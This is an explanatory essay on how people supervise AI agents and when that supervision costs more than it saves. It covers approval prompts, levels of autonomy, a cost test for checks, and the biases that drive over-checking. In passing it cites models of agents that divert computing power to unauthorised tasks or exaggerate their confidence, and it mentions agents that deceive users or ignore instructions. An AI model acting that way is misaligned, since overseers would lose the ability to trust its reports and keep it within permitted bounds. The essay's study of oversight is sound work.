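# Human over-control of AI agents and what it costs

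## AI agents and the ways people control them

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers. People use agents for programming, correspondence, research and shopping. How people control agents is clearest in programming, because programmers already had formal procedures for checking one another's work and now use them to check agents' work too.

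### One task, from request to merged change

Suppose customers of an online shop complain about wrong dates on their invoices, and a developer at the shop asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix the bug. She runs the agent on her computer and is cautious with it. *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of late November 2026, describes most of the controls she encounters.

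1. Before she types anything, some rules already apply. Her employer may have banned certain commands outright, and such a ban holds in every mode of the program.
2. She writes the request, and can attach conditions to it, such as that the agent must publish nothing until she has looked.
3. The agent reads the code and drafts a plan. It cannot edit the source files until she approves the plan, which she can also rewrite or send back.
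4. The agent starts work. Before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, the program halts and shows her an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action.
5. Between prompts she can watch the agent's steps on her screen and interrupt.
6. When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request. A colleague reads the change, then approves it or asks for revisions.
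7. Someone merges the change, and it joins the code that runs the shop. If the invoices go wrong again, the team can still undo it.

That makes seven places to intervene, for one wrong date.

A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. GitHub, whose site many teams use to store and share code, describes the process in *About pull requests*. The developer creates a branch, a separate version of the code where experiments cannot damage the main one. They save changes there and then propose merging the branch back. The resulting page shows a description, the history of the change, the results of automated tests, and the changed lines. In code review, colleagues read the changes line by line, comment, ask for corrections and eventually approve. A team can require approvals and passing tests before merging.

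People control other agents at different points. When a developer assigns a bug report to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, the agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's side and opens a draft pull request, and GitHub logs the key steps for the team to follow. People then exercise control mainly at the pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, by default the project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person clicks to allow them, because those workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. If the project requires approvals, the requester's own approval does not count towards the required number, so a second person has to review the work.

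### Agents, delegation and oversight

Definitions of "agent" differ on how independently a system must act to count as one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, rather than only answering or asking permission at each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. The invoice agent asks permission so often that it barely qualifies under the first definition, but under the second it is an agent that somebody has chosen to control tightly. The second definition is more useful here because it leaves the amount of control open.

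Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide and act on a task without approval of each step. It can be partial, as when a developer approves the plan and then lets the agent edit freely, delegating the edits but keeping control of the design. Baum and colleagues connect this to an older idea from management theory, Peter Drucker's manager who sets goals and constraints, doesn't interfere during the work, and judges the result. They think the analogy fails in one respect. A manager can ask subordinates whether they see why something matters, and employees absorb a firm's unwritten expectations over time. Neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the person delegating has to write down much more.

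The supervisor is the person who answers for an agent's work and can approve, stop or correct it. Someone else may issue the request. Feng and colleagues call whoever issues it the "user", which can even be another AI agent. In the invoice case, the developer and the reviewing colleague share the supervisor's role. Oversight is everything a supervisor does to check, limit or correct the agent. It takes time and attention, and it becomes over-control when its expected burden exceeds the expected harm it prevents.

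### Four forms of control

Some controls are in place before the agent does anything. As of June 2026, *Agent approvals & security*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two separate layers. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex on a developer's own computer can write only in the current project's folder and temporary directories, and has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so the supervisor doesn't have to attend to them once they are in place.

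People can also limit an agent through written instructions. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, some of them confidential. Reading each reply before it goes out would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a message to her. She later inspects the logs and revises the rules. They call this anticipatory oversight. Unlike a sandbox, it can fail because she specified the rules badly or because the agent did not follow them.

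When an action needs prior approval, the agent cannot take it until a person says yes. The approval can cover a single command, a whole plan or a merge. One decision on a plan can replace dozens of prompts, but the supervisor then judges what the agent intends to do and does not see each action. Prior approval is the form of control that lets a person stop a particular harmful step in time, but it also leaves the agent idle whenever that person is unavailable.

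When a person supervises an agent by watching and interrupting, the agent carries on unless the person steps in, so not intervening counts as approval. Baum and colleagues point out that monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits tasks that people can undo. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits without prompts, so the developer can read them all together later. A pull request combines this kind of review with approval, because the reviewer sees finished work before it reaches customers. This is a large part of why programmers can let agents run. People can't undo an email once an agent has sent it, but they can review it first if the agent only writes drafts.

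### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers were grading these arrangements long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied people who operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed ten levels of automation to map the design options. In the condensed form that later writers usually give, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if the person asks at level 8, and only if it decides that the person should know at level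 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

An approval prompt corresponds almost exactly to level 5. But the scale fits a single decision better than a whole job. If the developer lets the agent edit files freely and reads the changes later, the edits are at about level 7, while the merge is still at level 5.

Feng and colleagues instead grade the whole working relationship by the role it leaves the user. They show how a developer could build an agent with the same abilities at each of five levels, using the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

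| Level | Role of the user | Division of work | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The user searches for reports; the agent suggests search terms and summarises a page at a click |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
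| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives feedback and direction | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user tells it to leave out the data for now |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions | The agent stops for a password, and again for a yes or no on the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report with figures |

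Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. A model's capability therefore does not by itself determine how much autonomy it should have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and also records which actions need approval and how a user can stop each agent.

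The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that could earn money if its user gave a simple approval carries similar risks to one that needs no approval. They also worry about disengaged users who approve without looking.

### Who sets the amount of control

The user has the most immediate control. In Claude Code, a keystroke changes the mode in the middle of a session, but many users will never press it and will keep the company's default. In versions current in late November 2026, interactive sessions normally start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Older versions started in the manual mode of the invoice example. A developer who had never touched the settings could therefore go from approving most actions to approving few after a software update and a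 one-time notice. In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex also offered an AI reviewer, but by default Codex still sent approval requests to the user.

Employers can overrule both. An administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar company settings for its own staff, which keep their agents inside a sandbox and require approval before an agent contacts an unfamiliar site. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats permission as a question of how much the organisation is willing to be accountable for, regardless of what the agent can technically do. It proposes five levels of permission, from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three, where a person at least monitors the work.

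In some fields, the law requires a minimum level of human control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, a category that does not cover every agent. Baum and colleagues argue that such rules assume identifiable moments when a person can step in, which agents often lack because they work through streams of small actions. They think oversight through rules set beforehand is arguably consistent with Article 14, which would mean that the law does not require a person to approve every step. Legal duties can also affect a product's settings. Sessions start in manual mode by default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.

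The agent also exercises some control when it stops to ask the user a question. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a software engineer's guide, Osmani (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which, on some of the hardest tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. How well this works depends on whether the agent can tell which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. It also depends on the company, since auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

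When several parties control an AI agent, each can easily assume that another is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers, deploying organisations and users should share the work of oversight, and that users currently do nearly all of it.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The invoice bug is a small job by current standards. In December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Osmani describes agents that plan, act, test and review in a loop until they meet a measurable goal, such as a web page that becomes usable in under a second. Osmani also describes manager agents that assign work to other agents and bring a person only the decisions that need human input. Osmani thinks some developers may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents.

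At that scale, step 4 of the invoice example stops being practical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action as agents' chains of action grow longer. It recommends fixed points for human decisions, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. But longer runs also give small mistakes more room to accumulate. Baum and colleagues stress that an agent's low-stakes steps can add up to severe damage, and a supervisor who checks the steps one at a time may miss it as easily as one who does not check at all.

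## When control is too much: a cost test

An AI agent's action is worth checking if the check prevents more expected harm than it costs. This depends on six quantities, which a supervisor can usually estimate only roughly. The last column below gives values for one of the invoice agent's approval prompts. The agent asks to run a command that could cause damage costing about $200 to repair, and the developer needs about two minutes, or $3 of her time, to read it properly.

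| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that the check catches a wrong action | 0.7 |
| L | Loss avoided by catching it | $200 |
| c | Cost of the check, including any delay | $3 |
| f | Chance that the check rejects a good action | 0.01 |
| G | Value lost by rejecting a good action | $20 |

If the developer lets the command run unread, her expected loss is p·L. If she checks it, she pays c, still bears the loss from errors she misses, p·(1 − d)·L, and occasionally rejects good work, at an average cost of (1 − p)·f·G. Comparing the two totals, the check pays when

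p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80. The right side is $3 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $20, or about $3.20, so the check costs more than it saves. It would break even if a mistake cost about $228. If the command ran on the shop's live customer database, where a mistake might cost $50,000, the same two-minute check would prevent $700 of expected loss.

Oversight is over-control when it fails this test, judged by what the supervisor could have known at the time. Near the break-even point, calling a check over-control means little. The $200 check would be worth its cost if she could read the command in one minute, or if the agent erred 2.3% of the time instead of 2%, and hardly anyone knows an agent's error rate that precisely. Misjudging such a case costs pennies, unless the same prompt recurs thousands of times.

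The last term is small here, but it can be the largest. A reviewer who turns down one good change in ten, each worth $500, adds $49 to the average cost of a review. A check that passes the test is still excessive if a cheaper control would do the same job. If a sandbox keeps the agent away from the live database, the possible loss falls from $50,000 back to $200, and the prompt is no longer worth the developer's time.

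American negligence law has used a test much like this one since 1947. A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with a cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on the barge. He ruled that an owner is liable if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the injury (L), or B < PL. He thought the tug's crew would have ignored an attendant's protest about the mooring lines, but that an attendant would have found the leak and called for help in time to save the cargo. The owner therefore shared responsibility only for the damage from the sinking. The court left open whether an attendant was needed at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but required one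 during working hours in the busy wartime harbour.

In 1985 the quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis analysed several manufacturing cases with a similar test from the statistician W. E. Deming, under which a plant should inspect either every item or none. The cost test is also all-or-nothing, because if one action is worth checking, so is every action with the same six values. Deming's criterion assumes a stable process, and in several of Papadakis's cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. That assumption fits coding agents poorly, because a new model version can change p overnight.

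### Warranted caution, empty checks and learning

Most worthwhile checks find nothing. A developer who reads 100 commands will catch one or two errors on average and approve nearly all the rest. Her review costs about $320 and, at $50,000 a mistake, prevents an expected $70,000 of damage, so her time is well spent even on the commands she approves. But a $200 check that is expected to prevent less than $200 of damage is a bad bet, even if it happens to catch an error.

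Some checks have stopped detecting anything, often because the supervisor's attention has faded. With d at zero, a check fails the cost test at any stakes. But calling this too much control would be misleading, because the check no longer controls anything. The supervisor needs a better check if a competent one would pass the test, and should otherwise drop the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that practitioners report large volumes of code passing through human review, but that the volume doesn't show whether the reviewers changed any verdict. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that d is well below 1. In its three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, people reading the agent's log of steps missed small but impactful errors.

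Other checks cost more than they save on the current action but make up the loss later, because the supervisor learns from them how reliable the agent is. Statisticians study this as the "apple tasting" problem. A worker in a packing plant can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, which makes it unsellable. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, point out that credit card fraud investigators face the same difficulty, since they learn whether a transaction was fraudulent only by investigating it. For a single apple, the decision rule is the cost test with a perfect check. Over many apples, it is worth tasting some that the rule would leave untasted, because the worker learns what rot looks like only from the apples they taste. Grant and Leslie analyse a method that acts on a random draw from the learner's current beliefs. They prove that the total loss from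 not knowing the truth at the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the loss per item shrinks towards zero.

The invoice example shows how large this value can be. Suppose the developer thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the agent gets 1% of these $200 commands wrong and a one-in-four chance that it gets 5% wrong. Her average estimate is 2%, so she expects any single check to cost more than it saves. But if the true rate is 5%, each check gains her about $3.80. She could check the next 100 commands, at an expected net cost of about $40, and continue only if she finds at least two real errors. Over the following 1,000 commands, that policy gains about $620 on average compared with never checking. The trial loses money on average if fewer than about 65 commands remain after it. Wanting to learn about the agent is therefore a good reason to check its commands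 for a trial period, but a poor reason to keep checking them permanently.

A supervisor who keeps the task learns even less. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that may exaggerate its confidence, and in that model a user who does the task themselves observes nothing about the agent. Under-delegation can therefore sustain itself, because a user who never delegates doesn't get the evidence that would justify delegating.

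### Disuse and misuse

In 1997, long before AI agents, Parasuraman and Riley defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation and misuse as over-reliance on it. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for how people will perform in the jobs left to them, and argued that it can promote both disuse and misuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rarely the danger occurs, which amounts to leaving p out of the cost test.

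*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes disuse and misuse in terms of gains and losses. A rational person relies on an automated aid when that maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better. Under-delegation is disuse in this sense. Over-control is a wider category, because a developer can use an agent all day and still read far too many of its commands. Skipping a worthwhile check is a form of misuse.

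The same person can rely on a computer too much or too little, depending on how the work is arranged. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, students saw a computer's verdict before giving their own. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more over-reliance than under-reliance. In other experiments, students saw the verdict only after committing to an answer, then chose whether their rewards would depend on their own performance or the computer's. Of those who had learned that the computer did far better, 81% still chose their own performance.

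The first result looks different when we count total errors. Some students had a computer that was right 90% of the time. If the 27% and 13% rates held for them, then in 1,000 photographs they would follow the computer on 27 of the 100 it got wrong and overrule it on 117 of the 900 it got right. People can be more likely to go wrong when the aid fails and still make more errors by overruling it when it is right, because it is right so often. Any claim that people trust agents too much or too little needs both the error rates and how often the agent is right and wrong.

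### When the numbers are hard to know

The error rate is usually the least certain quantity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. An agent's record in one setting also may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude did poorly at first. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

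For a single decision, though, only the supervisor's average estimate of p matters, because both sides of the inequality are linear in it. If she starts with no information about the error rate, Laplace's rule of succession puts it at 1/(n + 2) after n actions that all turned out well. That estimate falls below 2.3%, the break-even rate for the $200 command, after 42 actions. Being 95% sure that the rate is below 2.3% is more than the test requires for a $200 risk, and it would take about 130 actions that all turned out well. If her only evidence is her own checks, which miss three errors in ten, it would take nearly 190.

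*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proves the more conservative result that an organisation should never give AI recommendations more authority because uncertainty has risen, but should do so when evidence becomes more informative. The claim about uncertainty depends heavily on the assumption that greater authority becomes less valuable as uncertainty rises. That is plausible when the stakes are large, but it does not follow from the cost test alone.

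Supervisors can also misjudge p if they look only at work that a reviewer has already corrected. In an example from *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), an agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors, so 90% of the delivered work is right. A manager who sees only the delivered work would put the error rate at 10% when the agent's actual rate is 33%, and might cut the reviews that produced the good result. Azevedo recommends recording the agent's success rate before correction and basing the agent's authority on that record.

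L has to include losses that fall on other people, or the test measures only what suits the supervisor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents' work is getting cheaper much faster than human verification, which makes it privately rational for firms to deploy unverified agents while others carry part of the risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a related result in a model where agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. Each owner takes that risk as given and ignores their own contribution to it. More verification does not necessarily raise welfare in this model, because if all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents' incentive to divert computing power partly recovers. A small coordinated shift of spending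 from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare.

Comparing total costs with total losses may be the wrong test when different people bear them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* discusses Ford's defence of its Pinto car in the 1970s. Ford argued that leaving out an $11 safety feature was not negligent, because adding it to every car would have cost $137 million and avoided $49.5 million in damages. The jury disagreed. The article proposes comparing individuals before totals, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the one who faces the greatest expected loss. On this view, saving thousands of users a few seconds each might not justify exposing one customer to a serious leak of personal data. That seems right for severe harms, and it means that a supervisor can owe the people at risk a check that fails the cost test. Legal duties of oversight, such as those in the EU's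 AI Act, apply regardless of a firm's own calculations, although Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Act's obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A second check is worth less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If a command that could cause a $5,000 loss still has about a 0.6% chance of error after one review, a second reviewer who independently catches 70% of errors would prevent about $21.50 of expected loss. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the first and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, the figure falls to about $3.07, which is less than the check costs. Catalini and colleagues warn of this problem when one AI system verifies another, because the two may share blind spots. In an example from Azevedo, quality at the final stage of a workflow drops by 29% when a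 source shared by several earlier stages fails.

An agent's errors can be correlated. If an agent processing 500 invoices has misunderstood the date format, it will get all of them wrong, and a reviewer who catches the error in the first invoice can prevent it in the other 499. This favours reading a few early results carefully over skimming all of them.

Irreversibility matters mainly because it raises L, which is the whole harm when people can't undo an action but only the cost of noticing and repairing the mistake when they can. For large irreversible harms, the exact error rate stops mattering. If the possible loss is $10 million, the developer's $3 check pays unless the chance of error is below about one in two million, which no realistic track record could establish. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly points out that an agent's excellent general record may not justify the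 trust that a particular high-stakes task requires. Like the Singapore Consensus, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would focus human attention on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and it adds cases where uncertainty is high or an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. It also warns that more supervision is not automatically the answer. A backup or a delay before sending can make an action reversible for less than a careful check would cost. For losses that a person or firm could not survive, expected value is too lenient a standard, and some additional risk aversion is reasonable.

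### When a rational worker delegates or verifies

The cost test assumes that the agent already has the task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also lets the worker do the task by hand, so the same calculation covers under-delegation. In the paper's model, a rational worker has one task and an AI system with a known, fixed success rate. The worker chooses whether to delegate and how much effort to put into verification. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns and at a rising cost. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The model has no false rejections, so f is zero.

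Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them and how well they can spot the AI's mistakes. Their employer, the institution in the model, cares more about success than they do and gives only partial weight to their effort. It judges them by results and does not control how they work.

Workers who spot errors well enough delegate the task and verify the result. Those who are poor at spotting errors do the task by hand if they are efficient at it, and delegate without checking if they are not. The decision to verify is essentially the cost test. Here L is the worker's stake in success times the chance that redoing the task succeeds, minus the cost of redoing it. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, a tiny change in skill can switch them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more than proportionally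 with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the work, but the main pattern remains.

In one numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker therefore loses 1.4 units on average by delegating without checks, and a worker who can't spot errors will delegate whenever doing the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The institution loses 2.6 units on average and values the saved effort at no more than 1.5, so unchecked delegation always harms it in this example, even when delegating is the worker's best choice.

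A more accurate AI can leave an institution worse off. Take a worker who succeeds at a task 75% of the time by hand, using 1 unit of effort, and who cannot spot errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker would lose 1.4 units by delegating and save only 1, so they do the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, which leaves the institution 1 unit worse off. A small improvement in a worker's ability to spot errors can have the same effect, because the worker may start delegating before the checks are good enough for the institution.

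This suggests that institutions should invest in workers' ability to verify. In the example, if training costs the same for either skill, it is usually cheaper for workers to meet the required standard by getting better at spotting errors than by getting faster at the task. Rewarding verification directly, where the institution can observe it, also leads more workers to verify and narrows the range of conditions under which AI lowers quality. A fixed bonus for success helps with some workers and backfires with others.

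Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data using chest X-ray readings, and work through one clinician's results in detail. A case counted as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The AI's help cut the average time per case by about a third. Using the model, they estimated that the clinician spent most of the remaining time on verification and caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, so working by hand comes out better in the model. The difference of two cases in 38 could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

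The model assumes that workers know how good the AI is. In an extension, workers who overestimate it delegate more, which lowers quality in more cases. Those who underestimate it delegate less, so their institution misses some of the gains from verified delegation but also avoids some of the losses from careless delegation. The model also assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker, so the main problem it describes is unchecked delegation. If a worker would take most of the blame for a failure, their private stake could exceed the institution's, and they would then verify more than the institution wants.

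## Risk aversion, loss aversion and fear of blame

The cost test weighs a dollar of loss and a dollar of gain equally and uses only averages. Most people don't judge risks this way, so they may check an agent more than the test justifies, or do the task themselves.

*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) defines risk aversion as accepting a lower expected value in return for less risk. Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of their prospect theory in 1979, and later estimates suggest that losses weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. Narrow framing means judging each gamble on its own. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. This makes them too cautious, because they overlook how risks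 average out over many decisions.

### One task and a hundred tasks

Suppose a supervisor can hand a small task to an agent. With a chance of 0.95 the agent saves $10, and with a chance of 0.05 it makes a mistake that costs $100. The expected value is

0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = +$4.50

A supervisor who counts losses double arrives at

0.95 × $10 − 2 × 0.05 × $100 = −$0.50

and refuses. The textbook reason for risk aversion, that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, can't explain this refusal. If doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, a person who owns $50,000 should value the task less than a cent below $4.50.

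Over 100 such tasks, the expected gain is $450. The supervisor loses money overall only if the agent fails at least ten times, which has about a 3% chance of happening if the failures are independent. If she adds up the results before counting losses double, the batch is still worth about $445 to her. If she judges the tasks one at a time, which is called narrow framing, loss aversion leads her to turn down all 100.

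In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson reported that he had offered a colleague a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague declined, but said he would accept 100 such flips. Many people are wary even of the repeated bet. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered undergraduates a package of 150 small gambles. The chance of losing money overall was 1 in 300, but the students put it at 1 in 4 on average, and only 49% accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted. A supervisor who sees an agent's results over its last 100 tasks may therefore judge the next task better than one who sees only the approval prompt.

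Loss aversion is harder to apply to checks, because a check has a cost too. In the invoice example, reading a command cost about $3.20 and prevented $2.80 of expected damage. If the developer feels the damage as a loss but sees the two minutes of reading as a normal part of her job, the damage counts double, at $5.60, and she reads the command. If she also feels the lost minutes as a loss, both amounts double and loss aversion doesn't change her decision. Over-control is therefore more likely where nobody counts the time spent checking.

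People also tend to picture the worst outcome and neglect its probability. Rabin and Bazerman give the example of extended warranties, for which sellers pay out only about 20 cents in claims per dollar collected. A $3 check on a command that could do $40 of damage is about as poor a purchase, since it prevents 56 cents of expected loss. Rabin and Bazerman add that overpriced insurance can increase a person's total risk by using up savings that would have covered other emergencies. Similarly, a supervisor who has read 50 harmless commands has less attention left for the live database.

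Uneven caution wastes money as well. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1986, 84% of participants preferred a sure $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The two unpopular choices give the same chances of losing $750 and gaining $250, which is $10 better either way. A firm can make the same mistake if its lawyers approve every routine email an agent writes while its sales team lets another agent negotiate prices without supervision.

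Narrow framing can also produce too little control. Kahneman and Lovallo thought that people who treat a problem as unique make over-optimistic forecasts, because they rely on the plan in front of them and neglect how similar plans turned out. So a supervisor who reads an agent's sensible-looking plan may expect too much of it.

### When the risks don't average out

The 3% figure depends on failures being independent, but copies of one model share their faults. In the extreme case, the agent gets either all 100 tasks right or all 100 wrong. The supervisor then has a 95% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 5% chance of losing $10,000. The average gain is still $450, but grouping the tasks has removed none of the risk, and someone who counts losses double should still refuse. Rabin and Bazerman make an exception for such cases, since 100 bets on the same coin flip are one large bet.

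Most agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 19 in 20 versions of an agent fail on 4% of tasks, and 1 in 20 has a fault that raises the rate to 24%. The average is still 5%. The chance of an overall loss on 100 tasks rises from about 3% with independent failures to about 6%, and the losses are much bigger. The chance of losing more than $1,000 rises from under one in a million to over 4%. Even so, the batch is worth about $367 to the supervisor who counts losses double.

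Reading early results carefully limits the damage, as with the misread invoice dates. In a trial of 20 tasks, a sound version would fail 0.8 times on average and a faulty one 4.8 times, so the supervisor could usually stop the faulty one after losing about $330. A trial won't reveal a fault that appears only under unusual conditions, such as the end of the tax year.

### Betrayal aversion

People may also demand better odds when a risk depends on someone else's choice. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered participants a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. The gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of $15 is above about 29%. Participants stated the lowest chance they would accept. Their answers averaged 37% when a draw of marbles decided the outcome, and 32% when the draw also determined a second person's payment. The average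 rose to 54% when the second person decided and could earn more by leaving the participant with $8. Participants therefore wanted about $1.54 more in expected value to rely on the second person's decision than on a draw that set both payments.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, the extra distress people feel when someone they trusted takes advantage of them. The groups were small, with 25 to 31 decision makers each, but Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Turkey. A rival explanation is that people dislike giving up control to another person, whatever that person does with it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data can't separate the two. They favour betrayal aversion because in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who had repaid a generous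 wage with little effort, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

None of these participants dealt with an AI agent. An agent that gets a date format wrong gains nothing from the mistake, so it resembles the marbles more than the partner. Betrayal aversion may therefore add little to people's desire to control it, but could add more if an agent appeared to deceive its user or ignore an instruction. People might then demand more reliability from the agent than from a simple script that fails equally often.

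### Defensive decisions and blame

A supervisor can judge the risks correctly and still check too much because she expects blame. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions. In a defensive decision, a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another that offers more personal protection if things go wrong. On average, the managers called 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year defensive, and 80% reported at least one. They identified a team's habit of looking for someone to blame after a failure as a major cause of defensive decisions, although a single survey can show only that the two are correlated.

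Suppose the developer in the invoice example would pay $100 to avoid the blame for a damaging command, and her employer pays for her time. Reading a command reduces her expected blame by 0.02 × 0.7 × $100 = $1.40 and costs her almost nothing, so she will read every one, even when each reading costs the firm more than it saves. She would read fewer if her manager also blamed her for delays.

Defensive decisions can also lead to less control. Artinger and colleagues mention investors who bought assets they considered overvalued before the 2008 financial crisis, because everyone else was buying. A manager whose competitors all let agents run unsupervised may feel safest doing the same.

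Several experiments suggest that people who work with AI are right to expect blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, in which participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. They were not told which member was at fault. They held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The likely reason is that they saw the AI as less autonomous. All four studies used imagined bank errors, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The studies also compared working with an AI to working with a colleague, not to working alone. Someone who does the task alone presumably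 takes all the blame, so these results give a supervisor a reason to check an agent more closely than a colleague, but no reason to do the task instead of delegating it.

*How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, a report from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a similar result for ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendations received more blame than managers who relied on human teams that used AI. They also felt more responsible and became less willing to make questionable decisions, so some of the caution that blame produces is useful.

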